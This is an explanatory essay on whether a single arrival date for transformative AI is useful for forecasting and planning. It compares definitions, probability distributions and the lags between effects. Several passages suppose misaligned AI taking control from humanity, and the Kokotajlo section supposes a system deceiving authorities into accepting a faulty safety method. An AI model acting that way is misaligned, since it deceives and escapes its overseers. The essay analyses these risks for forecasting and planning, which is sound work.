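# When a single arrival date for transformative AI helps forecasting and when it misleads

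## What a single arrival date combines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some very high level of ability or change the world on a very large scale. Forecasters usually name one event, such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "transformative AI" (TAI), and give a year for it. Grant-makers have used the year to decide which projects to fund, and individuals use it to plan careers.

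A single arrival date combines changes that may come years apart. AI might transform research mathematics well before it transforms employment, and it might transform employment before it affects growth statistics or who holds political control. The meaning of a forecast of "transformative AI by 2035" therefore depends on which event the forecaster had in mind. Common definitions pick out quite different events, and each sets a single threshold, meaning one defined point that stands for the arrival of many effects.

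### Capability, diffusion, economic effect and power

A single arrival date tends to combine four things. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests or deploys it. Diffusion is the spread of AI use across firms, sectors and countries. Economic effect is the resulting change in output, wages and employment. Power over events is the ability of a company, government or AI system to decide what happens even when others object.

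If developers build software that prepares tax returns as well as an accountant does, the capability exists on the day the software passes a fair test. Diffusion starts when firms buy the software and connect it to their clients' records, and may be delayed until a regulator accepts returns that no human has signed. The economic effect, such as lower fees or fewer accountants, appears later still, and power over events hardly changes. In contrast, a system that breaks into other people's computers could shift power between states while adding almost nothing to economic output. Each effect has its own lag, which is the time between the capability existing and that effect appearing.

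Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, a study of how quickly AI might go from significant to overwhelming, treats the pace of capability and the pace of impact as separate quantities, either of which could be faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns could keep very capable AI out of the economy for decades. Or delays to adoption could shrink as the systems improve, so that impact accelerates faster than capability did. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation blocks almost all economic impact until a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals that its developers did not intend) suddenly takes control from humanity. Anyone watching gross domestic product (GDP) for a warning would see none until it was too late. Davidson calls economic metrics lagging indicators and expects the timing of impact to differ between the economy, employment and military power.

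### Transformative AI, AGI and "powerful AI"

The best-known definition of transformative AI comes from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" the rise of farming or the industrial revolution. Because this leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a longer version, under which AI qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

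- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

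The condition about jobs is a test of capability and cost, so AI could meet it before any employer switches to using it. The condition about science combines a capability with a judgment that historians can make only afterwards. The condition about surveillance and weapons concerns power. One definition therefore covers events that could happen decades apart. Karnofsky acknowledges that it is "far from precise" and that neither version strictly implies the other.

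The word "precipitates" adds another difficulty, because a transition can be under way long before most people feel it. A footnote in a later Open Philanthropy note on what the organisation means by "transformative AI" suggests that by 1810 the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed, although most of that impact had yet to occur. On this reading, the date of transformative AI is when the outcome becomes close to certain, and a person living through that year might notice very little. The note also warns that readers tend to underestimate the scale intended, because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller.

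Other definitions of transformative AI differ on whether the AI must already have begun to change society. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone found it far from obvious what would make an advance in AI comparable to the industrial revolution. They define transformative AI as having the "potential to lead to" practically irreversible change across most important aspects of life. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, prefers AI that "causes" significant, irreversible changes affecting all of society. Epoch AI, a forecasting institute, has defined it as AI that would bring about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution "if deployed widely". An unused system in a laboratory could meet the first and third definitions, but it would not meet Convergence Analysis's until the changes had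 begun.

In principle, AGI and superintelligence refer to what an AI can do, while transformative AI refers to what it does to the world, as the Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry explains. AGI usually means AI that matches or beats people across most cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed test for it. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures capability by economic work, but systems could meet it without anyone having hired them to do that work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that two people would probably disagree even about the year.

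Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be the looser of the two. AI that was brilliant at forming hypotheses and designing experiments could speed up science enough to qualify, even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities. Surveys of AI researchers add two more thresholds: high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can do every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL), when they can do every occupation.

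Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, quotes two of Amodei's descriptions from early 2025. One is AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". The other compares the capabilities of AI systems to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with profound economic, societal and security implications. Amodei thought this possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. Both descriptions are about capability, and the second treats the economic and security consequences as following from it, with no separate date.

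### Cotra's tenfold acceleration

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report by Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra, estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. Cotra needed a more exact definition of "transformative" than a comparison with history, so she used a tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy. In *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, she explained that she chose ten because growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution to roughly 1% after it. Growth today is 2 to 3% a year, so transformative AI would be AI capable of raising it to 20 to 30%.

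An economy that grows at a constant annual rate g doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3% and about 2.6 years at 30%. After ten years, the economy is about a third larger at 3% growth and nearly fourteen times its original size at 30%. At 2% and 20%, the lower ends of Cotra's ranges, the doubling times are 35 years and 3.8 years. In an earlier interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she used rounder figures, with the doubling time falling from 25 years to two and a half.

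The historical acceleration used as a yardstick itself took many decades. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* tabulates doubling times for world output from a data set by the economist David Roodman: about 223 years for 1820, 83 for 1870 and 33 for 1913. Growth therefore sped up less than sevenfold over those 93 years. Someone in 1800 who forecast a date for "the tenfold acceleration" would have been giving a single date to a process that lasted longer than a human life.

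Cotra's definition refers to the growth that would happen if the developers sold the software in a free market and people used it wherever it was profitable. The date therefore depends on when the software becomes capable of producing the acceleration, even if slow adoption delays the growth itself. It would not change if hospitals took fifteen years to change their procedures, or if a government kept the best systems for military use. Cotra told the Future of Life Institute that the growth might then never be observed in full.

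The proviso means that a forecaster can no longer check the date against the growth figures, because 3% growth is compatible both with software that falls short and with software that nobody has been allowed to use. Judging whether AI has crossed the threshold means estimating what would have happened in a freer market, and economists could disagree about that for years. The forecaster must also assume how fast firms in that imagined market would adopt AI. Cotra told AXRP that a transformative model released into the world as it was then would double the economy within a couple of years, which assumes that firms would reorganise very fast. Davidson makes a similar assumption explicit in his summary for Open Philanthropy, where AI can "readily" perform a task if the engineering and the changes to workflow would be profitable and organisations could finish them within a year of making them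 a priority.

Cotra's 2020 report forecasts the year in which someone could afford the computation to train a single transformative model, and she used that year as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. She noted that the proxy might be too late, because many specialised systems could together transform the economy sooner, or too early, because a shortage of data or training environments could delay a model whose computation was already affordable. A newspaper that reports her median as the year in which AI transforms the economy ignores the time needed for training, adoption and economic growth.

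An invented sequence of events shows how much the choice of threshold matters to a forecast of "by 2035".

| Event in the invented case | Year | What has been reached |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work | 2031 | AGI as in OpenAI's charter |
| Software is good and cheap enough that free adoption would bring 30% growth | 2033 | Cotra's transformative AI |
| A government's AI surveillance makes it impossible to remove from office | 2034 | A shift of power, and perhaps Karnofsky's condition on surveillance |
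| Most large firms have rebuilt their work around AI | 2038 | Wide diffusion |
| World output grows by 20% in a year | 2041 | An economic effect visible in statistics |

The forecast of arrival "by 2035" was right under the first three rows' definitions and wrong under the last two. A trade union that took it to mean mass unemployment by 2035 would have prepared too early, and a constitutional court that waited for the growth figures would have acted seven years too late.

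### Reading a timeline as a distribution

Even with the threshold fixed, a careful forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of dates when AI might cross it. Strictly speaking, a timeline is this probability distribution. Forecasters commonly summarise it with the median, the mode or an 80% interval. The median is the date by which arrival has a 50% chance. The mode is the most likely year. The 80% interval runs from the date by which arrival has a 10% chance to the date by which it has a 90% chance.

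Ord's example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year, the mode, is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The curve is lopsided because AI this capable can arrive only slightly before the peak but long after it, and the long right tail puts the median after the mode.

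The probability of arrival "by 2035" is the share of a forecast's probability curve that lies before that year. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after. These add up to 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037, so the probability for "by 2035" is between the two. Ord's forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, which puts "by 2035" below 50%. Part of the gap comes from their different thresholds. Ord is forecasting AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, while Kokotajlo is forecasting performance on cognitive tasks.

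A median forecast can also move because the forecaster changes the threshold for "transformative". Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's 2020 report gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 90% chance only after 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050, and by 2022 she had moved it to about 2040. She attributed the largest part of the change to a new view that AI that was very good at programming might be enough to set off the transformation, by speeding up AI research, even if it did not learn new things as efficiently as people do. She said she had "in some sense" lowered her bar for "transformative", so faster progress in AI accounts for only some of the ten-year change.

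Ord's interval of roughly 2029 to 2126 reflects uncertainty about when AI will cross one threshold, though its width is easy to misread as the length of the transition. The interval doesn't show how long jobs, growth and political control would take to change afterwards, or whether some of them would change beforehand. A forecaster could be nearly certain of the year in which a capability arrives and still have no idea how long the later changes would take, and a single distribution of arrival dates can't show the second uncertainty.

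Forecasters disagree about how much this matters. Ord and others who defend a single threshold think a rough marker for civilisation-wide change is useful even if nobody can later agree on the year AI passed it. They need only one date, with its uncertainty, to separate plans that will produce results in time from those the change is likely to disrupt.

Critics of a single arrival date argue that AI affects research, employment, growth and political control through different mechanisms and after different delays, so no one date describes them all. They want forecasters to name each effect and date it separately.

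## Deciding what the date is for

Whether a single coarse date is good enough depends on the decision it will inform. Toby Ord defends a coarse threshold because he wants a date by which work on AI must have paid off. A labour ministry or a student choosing a degree would use a date for other purposes and may need a different one.

### Ord's case for a coarse threshold

In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord grants that terms such as AGI are vague but argues that they can still be useful. He compares them to a cloud on a mountain that hikers see from far below. As they climb, the haze thickens gradually, so no single step takes them into the cloud, but at some point they are plainly inside it, and later they are above it. Expecting the cloud also helped them prepare, since they roped themselves together for the poor visibility and brought cameras for the view from the top.

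In this analogy, AGI is the cloud and superintelligence is the clear air above it. Ord thinks such concepts help most while the hikers are still on the ground planning a route, and much less once they reach the haze at the cloud's edge. In March 2026 he thought the air was "getting a bit misty", because an article in Nature had argued that current systems should count as AGI. By July he had told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that AGI was no longer quite the right thing to forecast. He did not think current models qualified, but he could not show that someone who disagreed was obviously wrong.

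He therefore forecasts a later threshold, which he calls transformative AI. His three examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. In the interview he calls this threshold the deadline for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

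A rough deadline can be enough to settle a choice. Ord's example is writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. The author has to plan it, find a publisher and write it, then wait about a year for printing and another year or so for readers to act on it. After his book *The Precipice* came out, Ord thought there was no time for another. He now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would have with no deadline.

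The same calculation applies to other projects. Suppose a slow project would do k times as much good as the best quick alternative if it finished in time, and no good if it finished late. It is still the better choice if the chance of finishing late is below 1 − 1/k. At Ord's 20%, the book has to be more than 1.25 times as good as the alternative. A project twice as good is the better choice if its chance of being late is below 50%, and one ten times as good if the chance is below 90%. Ord thinks tenfold advantages are not that uncommon among slow projects such as founding an organisation or a research field. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

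### The objection that Ord's examples differ

One reader of the Forethought essay compared Ord's problem to dating the end of the Middle Ages. Common choices are the fall of Constantinople in 1453, the Gutenberg Bible in 1455, Columbus's first voyage in 1492 and Luther's theses in 1517, and the reader suggested averaging them to about 1480. That date would do for arranging the rooms of a museum, but it is 25 years too late for a history of printing and 37 years too early for a history of the Reformation.

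Another commenter objected that Ord's three examples differ significantly from one another and that each is vague. The commenter did not know how anyone would test whether AI "could take over", and expected people to argue about it for years, as they have about AGI. It is also unclear how "permanently unemployable" differs from unemployed. Another Forethought reader asked whether Ord meant unemployment among the world's population, its labour force, or only the developed countries. About a quarter of the world's workers were in farming in 2019, so the answer could change the date considerably.

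Ord agreed that the examples are vague and might not all happen at the same time, but he knew of no precise, checkable definition that would serve the same purpose. He considered the question of when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. A forecaster who answered it would still have to forecast how that date relates to the deadline for alignment. The forecaster would also spend a lot of effort on the last 1% of jobs, some of which people might reserve for humans for reasons unrelated to how dangerous AI is, such as legal responsibility or personal relationships.

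The point about the second forecast is good. The deadline D equals M + L, where M is the date of the clearly defined marker and L is the gap from the marker to the deadline, which can be negative. Better wording reduces disagreement about M but doesn't affect L. If the deadline could fall anywhere from ten years before the marker to five years after it, a planner who knew the marker's exact date would still face a fifteen-year range. The complaint about the last 1% is weaker, because a forecaster could ask about 90% of remote jobs instead and avoid much of the problem.

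However, two of Ord's three examples have the same defect. Only the ability to take over marks the deadline for alignment. Mass unemployability and faster technological progress are stand-ins for it, and anyone who used them would have to estimate the gap. Ord joins the three examples with "or", but his own forecast leaves out unemployment and requires both of the other conditions. If AI became able to take over in 2033 and the rate of progress doubled only in 2036, the forecast's threshold would be met in 2036, three years after alignment had to work.

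A vague threshold also makes it harder to tell whether a forecaster was wrong. Ord told 80,000 Hours that forecasts of when AI *could* arrive if nothing held it back annoyed him, because the forecaster can explain any miss by citing whatever got in the way. But a threshold defined as AI that could take over "were it misaligned" is also conditional. If the system turns out to be well aligned, it won't take over, and observers may never agree on when a takeover first became possible.

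Ord's reply works for people who are choosing what to start now, years ahead of the threshold, and who can tolerate an error of a year or two. It doesn't help anyone who has to act right at the threshold. The hikers could rope up early because doing so was easy and worked anywhere in the cloud. A government that plans to halt AI training just before systems become able to take over gives up a lot for every month it halts too soon, so it needs to know when that point will come.

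### Whether an AGI date is actionable

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject planning around AGI altogether. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that a company's declaration that it has built AGI, or is about to, is "not actionable", meaning that it has no implications for how businesses should plan, how policymakers should react or which safety measures the world needs. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded and which affected the war almost at once. They expect that nobody will be able to observe the moment AGI arrives, and that its economic effects will have to wait for diffusion, which they think takes decades.

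This argument is mostly convincing for firms. An insurer deciding whether to let AI settle claims needs to know how often the software gets the insurer's own claims wrong and how much it costs to catch the errors. A laboratory's announcement that it has reached AGI doesn't change either number. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend careful experiments, which an insurer could run whether or not anyone had declared AGI.

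Narayanan and Kapoor's case is weaker for policymakers, as their own example of US restrictions on AI hardware exports to China shows. They think the controls widen the American lead by no more than a few months, which hardly matters if the effects of AI take decades to spread. Those months could matter a great deal if the effects came quickly, so the value of the policy depends on timing. Ord adds in the Forethought essay that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, which by 2035 would have had 13 years to improve. A government therefore has a reason to keep the controls if it expects the decisive period in 2028, but a reason to doubt them if it expects that period in 2035. Ord gave 80,000 Hours a similar example about a European alternative to American AI. Trying to build one is pointless if transformative AI is two years away, but could be the most important thing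 Europe does if it is ten years away.

A government can also prepare for several dates at once. Ord imagines a town beneath a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. One year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. It should start on the earthworks too, in case the eruption comes late. A mayor who planned for only one date would neglect either the evacuation plan or the earthworks.

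These cases all involve forecasts made years in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly discussing a declaration made when AI is at or near the threshold, which is where Ord also finds the concept least useful. Their deeper disagreement with him is over whether there is a deadline. In their view, capability alone does not give an AI system power, because people decide whether it may order materials or direct experiments, and can keep requiring human oversight however capable it becomes. If they are right, AI never reaches a point at which people can no longer stay in control, and there is much less reason to discount the value of a five-year book.

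Narayanan and Kapoor allow that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. This might cause some sudden effects, so they think early warning systems are important. These systems are useful only if they are running before the event, so their builders need at least a rough idea of how long they have. The builders need a date for recursive self-improvement, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AGI might arrive long before or after it.

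Some plans hardly depend on the date. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), she argued that the risk of catastrophe had been too high and too close for at least two years, and that most new forecasts make no difference to someone who already has a strong intervention. The calculation for slow projects partly supports her. A project three times as good as the alternative stays ahead until the chance of being late reaches 67%, so a new forecast that raises the chance from 20% to 40% doesn't change which project is better. Before asking for a forecast, a planner can work out how early the date would have to be to change the plan. If no believable date is that early, the forecast isn't worth much to them.

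### Three people who hear "median 2035"

Suppose that in January 2027 an alignment researcher, a labour ministry and a student choosing a degree all hear that the median forecast for transformative AI is 2035. The forecaster meant AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, but the three listeners don't hear that definition. The preparation times below are illustrative assumptions.

| Listener | Effect that needs a date | Preparation time | How well 2035 fits |
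|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher | AI able to take over if misaligned | 2 years to improve a current method, 8 to develop a new one | Right effect, but the median alone is not enough |
| Labour ministry | Large job losses in its own country | 4 years to pass a law and staff a support scheme | Wrong effect, and the true date could be earlier or later |
| Student | The end of graduate hiring in one occupation | 4 years of study | Wrong effect, and the true date could be earlier or later |

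The researcher gets the most from the forecast. A new method would be ready at the end of 2034 and has roughly an even chance of being in time, so it has to be about twice as good as the quick improvement. If there is also a 10% chance that AI crosses the threshold within two years, the quick improvement might come too late as well, and the new method needs to be only 1.8 times as good. The researcher would be wrong to read "2035" as eight guaranteed years. To avoid that mistake, they need the probability of arrival by 2029 as well as by 2035, and the median gives only the second.

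The researcher should also ask whether 2035 is when developers could build such a system or when they will. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists forecasting "could" instead of "will" among 14 mistakes Ord often sees. If governments agree a moratorium that holds until 2040, the researcher gains five years for the new method, which a "could" forecast would leave out. A diplomat negotiating the moratorium needs the "could" date, because the treaty has to be in force before anyone can build the system.

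AI may also make some research redundant by doing the same work before anyone needs the results. Ord considers a topic on which AI has a 50% chance of later doing more than a hundred times as much work as people could do now. That chance roughly halves the value of working on the topic today, and a 90% chance would cut the value about tenfold. A researcher applying this discount needs a separate forecast of when AI will be doing such research in bulk.

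The 2035 date badly misleads the labour ministry. If the ministry counts back four years from 2035, it will start work in January 2031 and have its scheme ready in January 2035. Unemployment might reach 10% in 2032, leaving people without support for three years. Ord thinks double-digit unemployment is possible by 2035 even if transformative AI has not yet arrived. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about diffusion, the ministry might set up an expensive scheme many years before the scheme is much needed. The ministry can't tell from the 2035 forecast which mistake it is making. It needs a forecast of job losses by occupation in its own country, and it could watch hiring figures in the meantime.

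The student would graduate in 2031 and might conclude that the degree would lead to only four years of work. That conclusion treats a takeover threshold as the date when jobs end, and it ignores the 50% chance that even the threshold comes later than 2035. Counting on those four years would be the opposite mistake. Ord suggested to 80,000 Hours that even a superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant new graduate, better than any human applicant for an entry-level job but without the experience to run a large company. He guessed that it would need between six months and 20 years to reach senior level, depending on the job. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, replied that AI might learn much faster, for instance because many copies could pool what they had learned.

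If Ord is right, AI would eliminate a profession's entry-level jobs before its senior ones. A law student could graduate in 2031 and find that firms had stopped taking trainees the year before, while the partners' jobs were safe for another decade. The student needs to know when firms in the chosen occupation will stop hiring beginners, and a general forecast of transformative AI gives very little information about that.

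### Decisions before and after the threshold

A student who wants to influence AI policy has another use for a date. In *Timelines to what?*, written for Coefficient Giving, Trevor Levin (2026) proposes that such people forecast when people will make the most important decisions about AI, instead of when AI will reach some capability. Levin expects important decisions both before and after AI reaches that threshold, so treating it as a deadline wrongly implies that later work counts for nothing. People have probably made some of these decisions already, and if humanity survives the most dangerous period, it will still have to decide how to use what AI can do.

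The two kinds of date can be years apart. Levin takes his figures from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts imply a 50% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research and development by March 2031. Greenblatt assigns roughly 15% of decision importance to the years before 2029, 25% to 2029–2032, 20% to 2033–2036 and 40% to later years. If importance is spread evenly within each period, the halfway point falls at the end of 2034, nearly four years after the capability median.

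Levin applies this to a master's degree in public policy that takes up 2027 and 2028. He assumes that the degree makes its holder 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036 and has no effect after that. With a fixed deadline at the end of 2033, seven years of work without the degree are worth the same as five years with it, at 1.4 times the effect. With Greenblatt's shares, taking the degree is slightly better. Up to the end of 2036, working without it scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, and taking it scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63.

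Levin then adjusts for leverage, meaning how much difference one person's work makes in each period. He triples the weight of the years before 2029, because fewer people are working on the problem now and because companies and political leaders who are already in place are easier to target. He divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three. After rescaling, the shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, and the degree scores about 60, compared with about 87 for the alternative.

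Levin warns that the multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong", since he adapted them from a 2024 internal survey on a slightly different question. But the result also holds with a multiplier smaller than three. With Greenblatt's shares, the degree is the worse choice once work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years. Whether early work has even that much extra leverage is in dispute, as the title of Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) indicates.

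In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin put Greenblatt's arguments for concentrating on early dates to Ord, who accepted most of them but thought they applied to some people more than others. A safety theorist with a decade to work might drift into unproductive theory. But someone with an even chance of reaching a senior government post on AI by 2035 would have plenty of short-term goals along the way, and Ord thought that was a reasonable career to pursue.

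## Checking whether the effects would arrive together

The researcher, the ministry and the student could all plan from one date if the risk of takeover, large job losses and the end of graduate hiring arrived within a year or two of each other. Some features of AI would make its effects arrive close together, and others would spread them over decades.

### What would bring the effects together

If one general ability lies behind many tasks, improving it will raise performance at all of them. Benchmark scores are consistent with such an ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) looked for hidden factors that could explain why the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used tests rise and fall together. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) ran a similar analysis on a snapshot of frontier models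 and got 79%. When Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs, the median rank correlation was 0.73, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories.

These figures probably overstate how closely separate skills are tied. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates the correlations. Similarly, height and vocabulary are correlated among children aged four to fourteen because both increase with age. A high correlation also doesn't mean that AI reaches human level at two skills in the same year. And benchmarks leave out much of what would matter for jobs or political power. *One Capability or Many?* tested the validity of economic benchmarks in two ways, and the results disagreed.

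The ease of copying AI would also bring the effects closer together. A medical school takes as long to train its second doctor as its first, but a developer with one AI system that can do a job can run as many copies as there are chips for. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines developers running millions of copies of a system as good as the best human researchers. He adds that AI could organise its own adoption. A company that bought computers had to hire an IT department and security experts, whereas a general AI system could do that work itself and plan staff training. This would shorten the delay in adoption in many industries at once.

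AI that automates AI research would do the most to make the effects arrive close together. Hadshar, MacAskill and Davidson (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three feedback loops in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production, which leads to better AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could fit a century of technological progress into a few years. New weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and other challenges would then arrive in rapid succession. If a century of progress took five years, two inventions that would have come thirty years apart would come eighteen months apart.

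That compression applies only to steps that research can speed up, so a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years still takes five years. The feedback loops also differ in this respect, since developers can test a software improvement in an existing data centre but have to build factories to make more chips.

### What would spread them out

An AI system can be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy, which researchers call jaggedness. Alexander notes that AI can already answer quantum physics problems, but it gets confused, loses track of its situation and makes things up. An effect that depends on one skill, such as breaking into computers, can arrive as soon as AI has that skill, but AI can't replace an office manager until it is good enough at all of the dozen skills the job requires.

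Effects that need the same capability can still arrive at different times because of running costs. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, observes that new capabilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. A political faction might pay a million dollars a day for a brilliant AI adviser. An accountancy firm would not pay that much to replace its staff, so they keep their jobs until the price falls below their wages.

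Physical work adds further delay. Before AI can accelerate the whole economy, companies may have to design and test new products and robots, build factories and chip plants, and then put the machines to use. Established competitors have already done this work.

Regulation can hold back an effect long after the technology is ready. In a written exchange between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took the rest of the time. An AI that designed one in an hour would hardly change when patients got it. Alexander thinks that if AI takes more than ten years to spread, regulation will almost certainly be the reason, though he notes that regulation delayed even the driverless-car company Waymo by only about five years. Some jobs need no government approval, so regulation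 would also make the effects arrive at different times in different industries.

Finally, a new technology often needs complementary inventions and new ways of working. In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett quotes the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer all required costly restructuring. At first, such a technology may reduce output and employment. A growth forecaster could therefore see output dip in the years when AI was improving fastest.

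### A model with one shared date and separate lags

A simple model, offered only as an illustration, shows how these forces combine. Effect *i* arrives at

A_i = T + L_i

where T is the date when the shared capability arrives and L_i is the effect's lag. Jaggedness can make a lag negative, because an effect that needs only one early skill may come before T. Suppose the lags are independent of T and of each other, and that all have the same variance, Var(L). Two effects then have only T in common, so their covariance is Var(T), and each has a variance of Var(T) + Var(L). The correlation between them is

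Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(L)).

The same fraction is the share of the variance in an effect's date that a forecaster would remove by learning T.

| | Capability far off | Capability near |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of T | 6 years | 2 years |
| Standard deviation of each lag | 2 years | 2 years |
| Standard deviation of each effect's date | 6.3 years | 2.8 years |
| Correlation between two effects | 36/40 = 0.9 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
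| Standard deviation of the gap between two effects | 2.8 years | 2.8 years |

As the capability gets closer, forecasters narrow down its arrival date, T, and more of the remaining uncertainty is about the lags before its effects arrive. The single date therefore resolves less of what a planner is still unsure about, even though it is more accurate. This fits Ord's view that a concept like AGI is most useful when AGI is still far off.

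The dates of two effects can be highly correlated even if the effects arrive years apart. Suppose job losses follow the capability by two years on average and faster growth follows by twelve. The correlation is still 0.9 in the far-off case, because it doesn't depend on the average lags. But a ministry that used one date for both effects would be ten years out on one of them. Given the correlation, a forecaster can reasonably start from T and add a separate average lag for each effect.

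In the model, a date for T also can't settle which effect comes first, because the gap between two effects, A_1 − A_2 = L_1 − L_2, doesn't depend on T. If both lags have the same average, either effect is equally likely to come first. If one lag is two years longer on average and the lags are normally distributed, the effect with the shorter average lag comes first about 76% of the time.

The weakest assumption is that the lags are independent. Strict regulation would lengthen many of them, and AI that organised its own adoption would shorten many. The effects would then be more closely correlated with each other than the formula implies, but no more closely correlated with T.

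Alexander's forecasts give a rough check on the invented numbers. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also estimates the lag between AGI and the point at which humanity would lose any plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate it. He gives a 25% chance that this lag is under 3 years, 50% that it is under 10 and 75% that it is under 50. The lower quartile and the median are seven years apart for both the AGI date and the lag. The median and the upper quartile are 11 years apart for the AGI date and 40 for the lag. On these figures the lag is at least as uncertain as the date, so the formula would give 0.5 or less even now. For the correlation to be 0.9, people would have to understand the lags far better than Alexander thinks he does.

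In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031. By the late 2030s, AI has automated more than half of jobs and superintelligence has arrived. Growth soars in the late 2030s and early 2040s, and humanity loses control of the outcome at around the same time. The large effects come close together, but several years after AGI. Someone who accepted this scenario could plan around a single date if it were the date of those effects rather than the date of AGI.

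### The point of no return

Lags between effects matter most to people who want to use one effect as a warning of another. Economic growth is a popular choice because Cotra's definition of transformative AI refers to it and governments already measure it. Kokotajlo argues that growth is a bad measure because the date that matters may come years before growth accelerates.

Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* defines the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He expects them to lose influence gradually in practice and uses a single day for simplicity. The date also depends on whose influence is considered. A government that can shut down data centres may keep its influence for years after independent researchers have lost theirs.

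He starts by claiming that AI progress would cause any acceleration in growth over the next twenty years or so, because he thinks alternatives such as space mining or fusion power are very unlikely to cause one by then. AI progress would also cause the point of no return, but possibly through different capabilities and after a different lag. Anyone who expects the two events to coincide therefore has to show that the capabilities are closely related and that the lags are similar.

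Kokotajlo describes several ways the point of no return could come before economic growth accelerates. An AI system could take over a government or win a war before companies had finished building the factories needed for faster growth. A misaligned system might only need to convince the authorities that a faulty safety method had worked. Rival powers might keep their best AI off the market, or AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that societies could no longer govern AI. He also notes that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could noticeably accelerate world growth, to something like 9% a year.

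A long list of scenarios makes it more likely that at least one of them happens, but a critic could write an even longer list of ways to make money from AI. Kokotajlo considers this objection and replies that faster growth might require AI to automate 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI might also be able to do the few tasks a takeover needs. The 30% is a guess, though growth plausibly needs a wide range of skills and a takeover a narrow one. But the narrow range doesn't have to come first, since AI could automate driving, bookkeeping and customer service without being able to outmanoeuvre a government.

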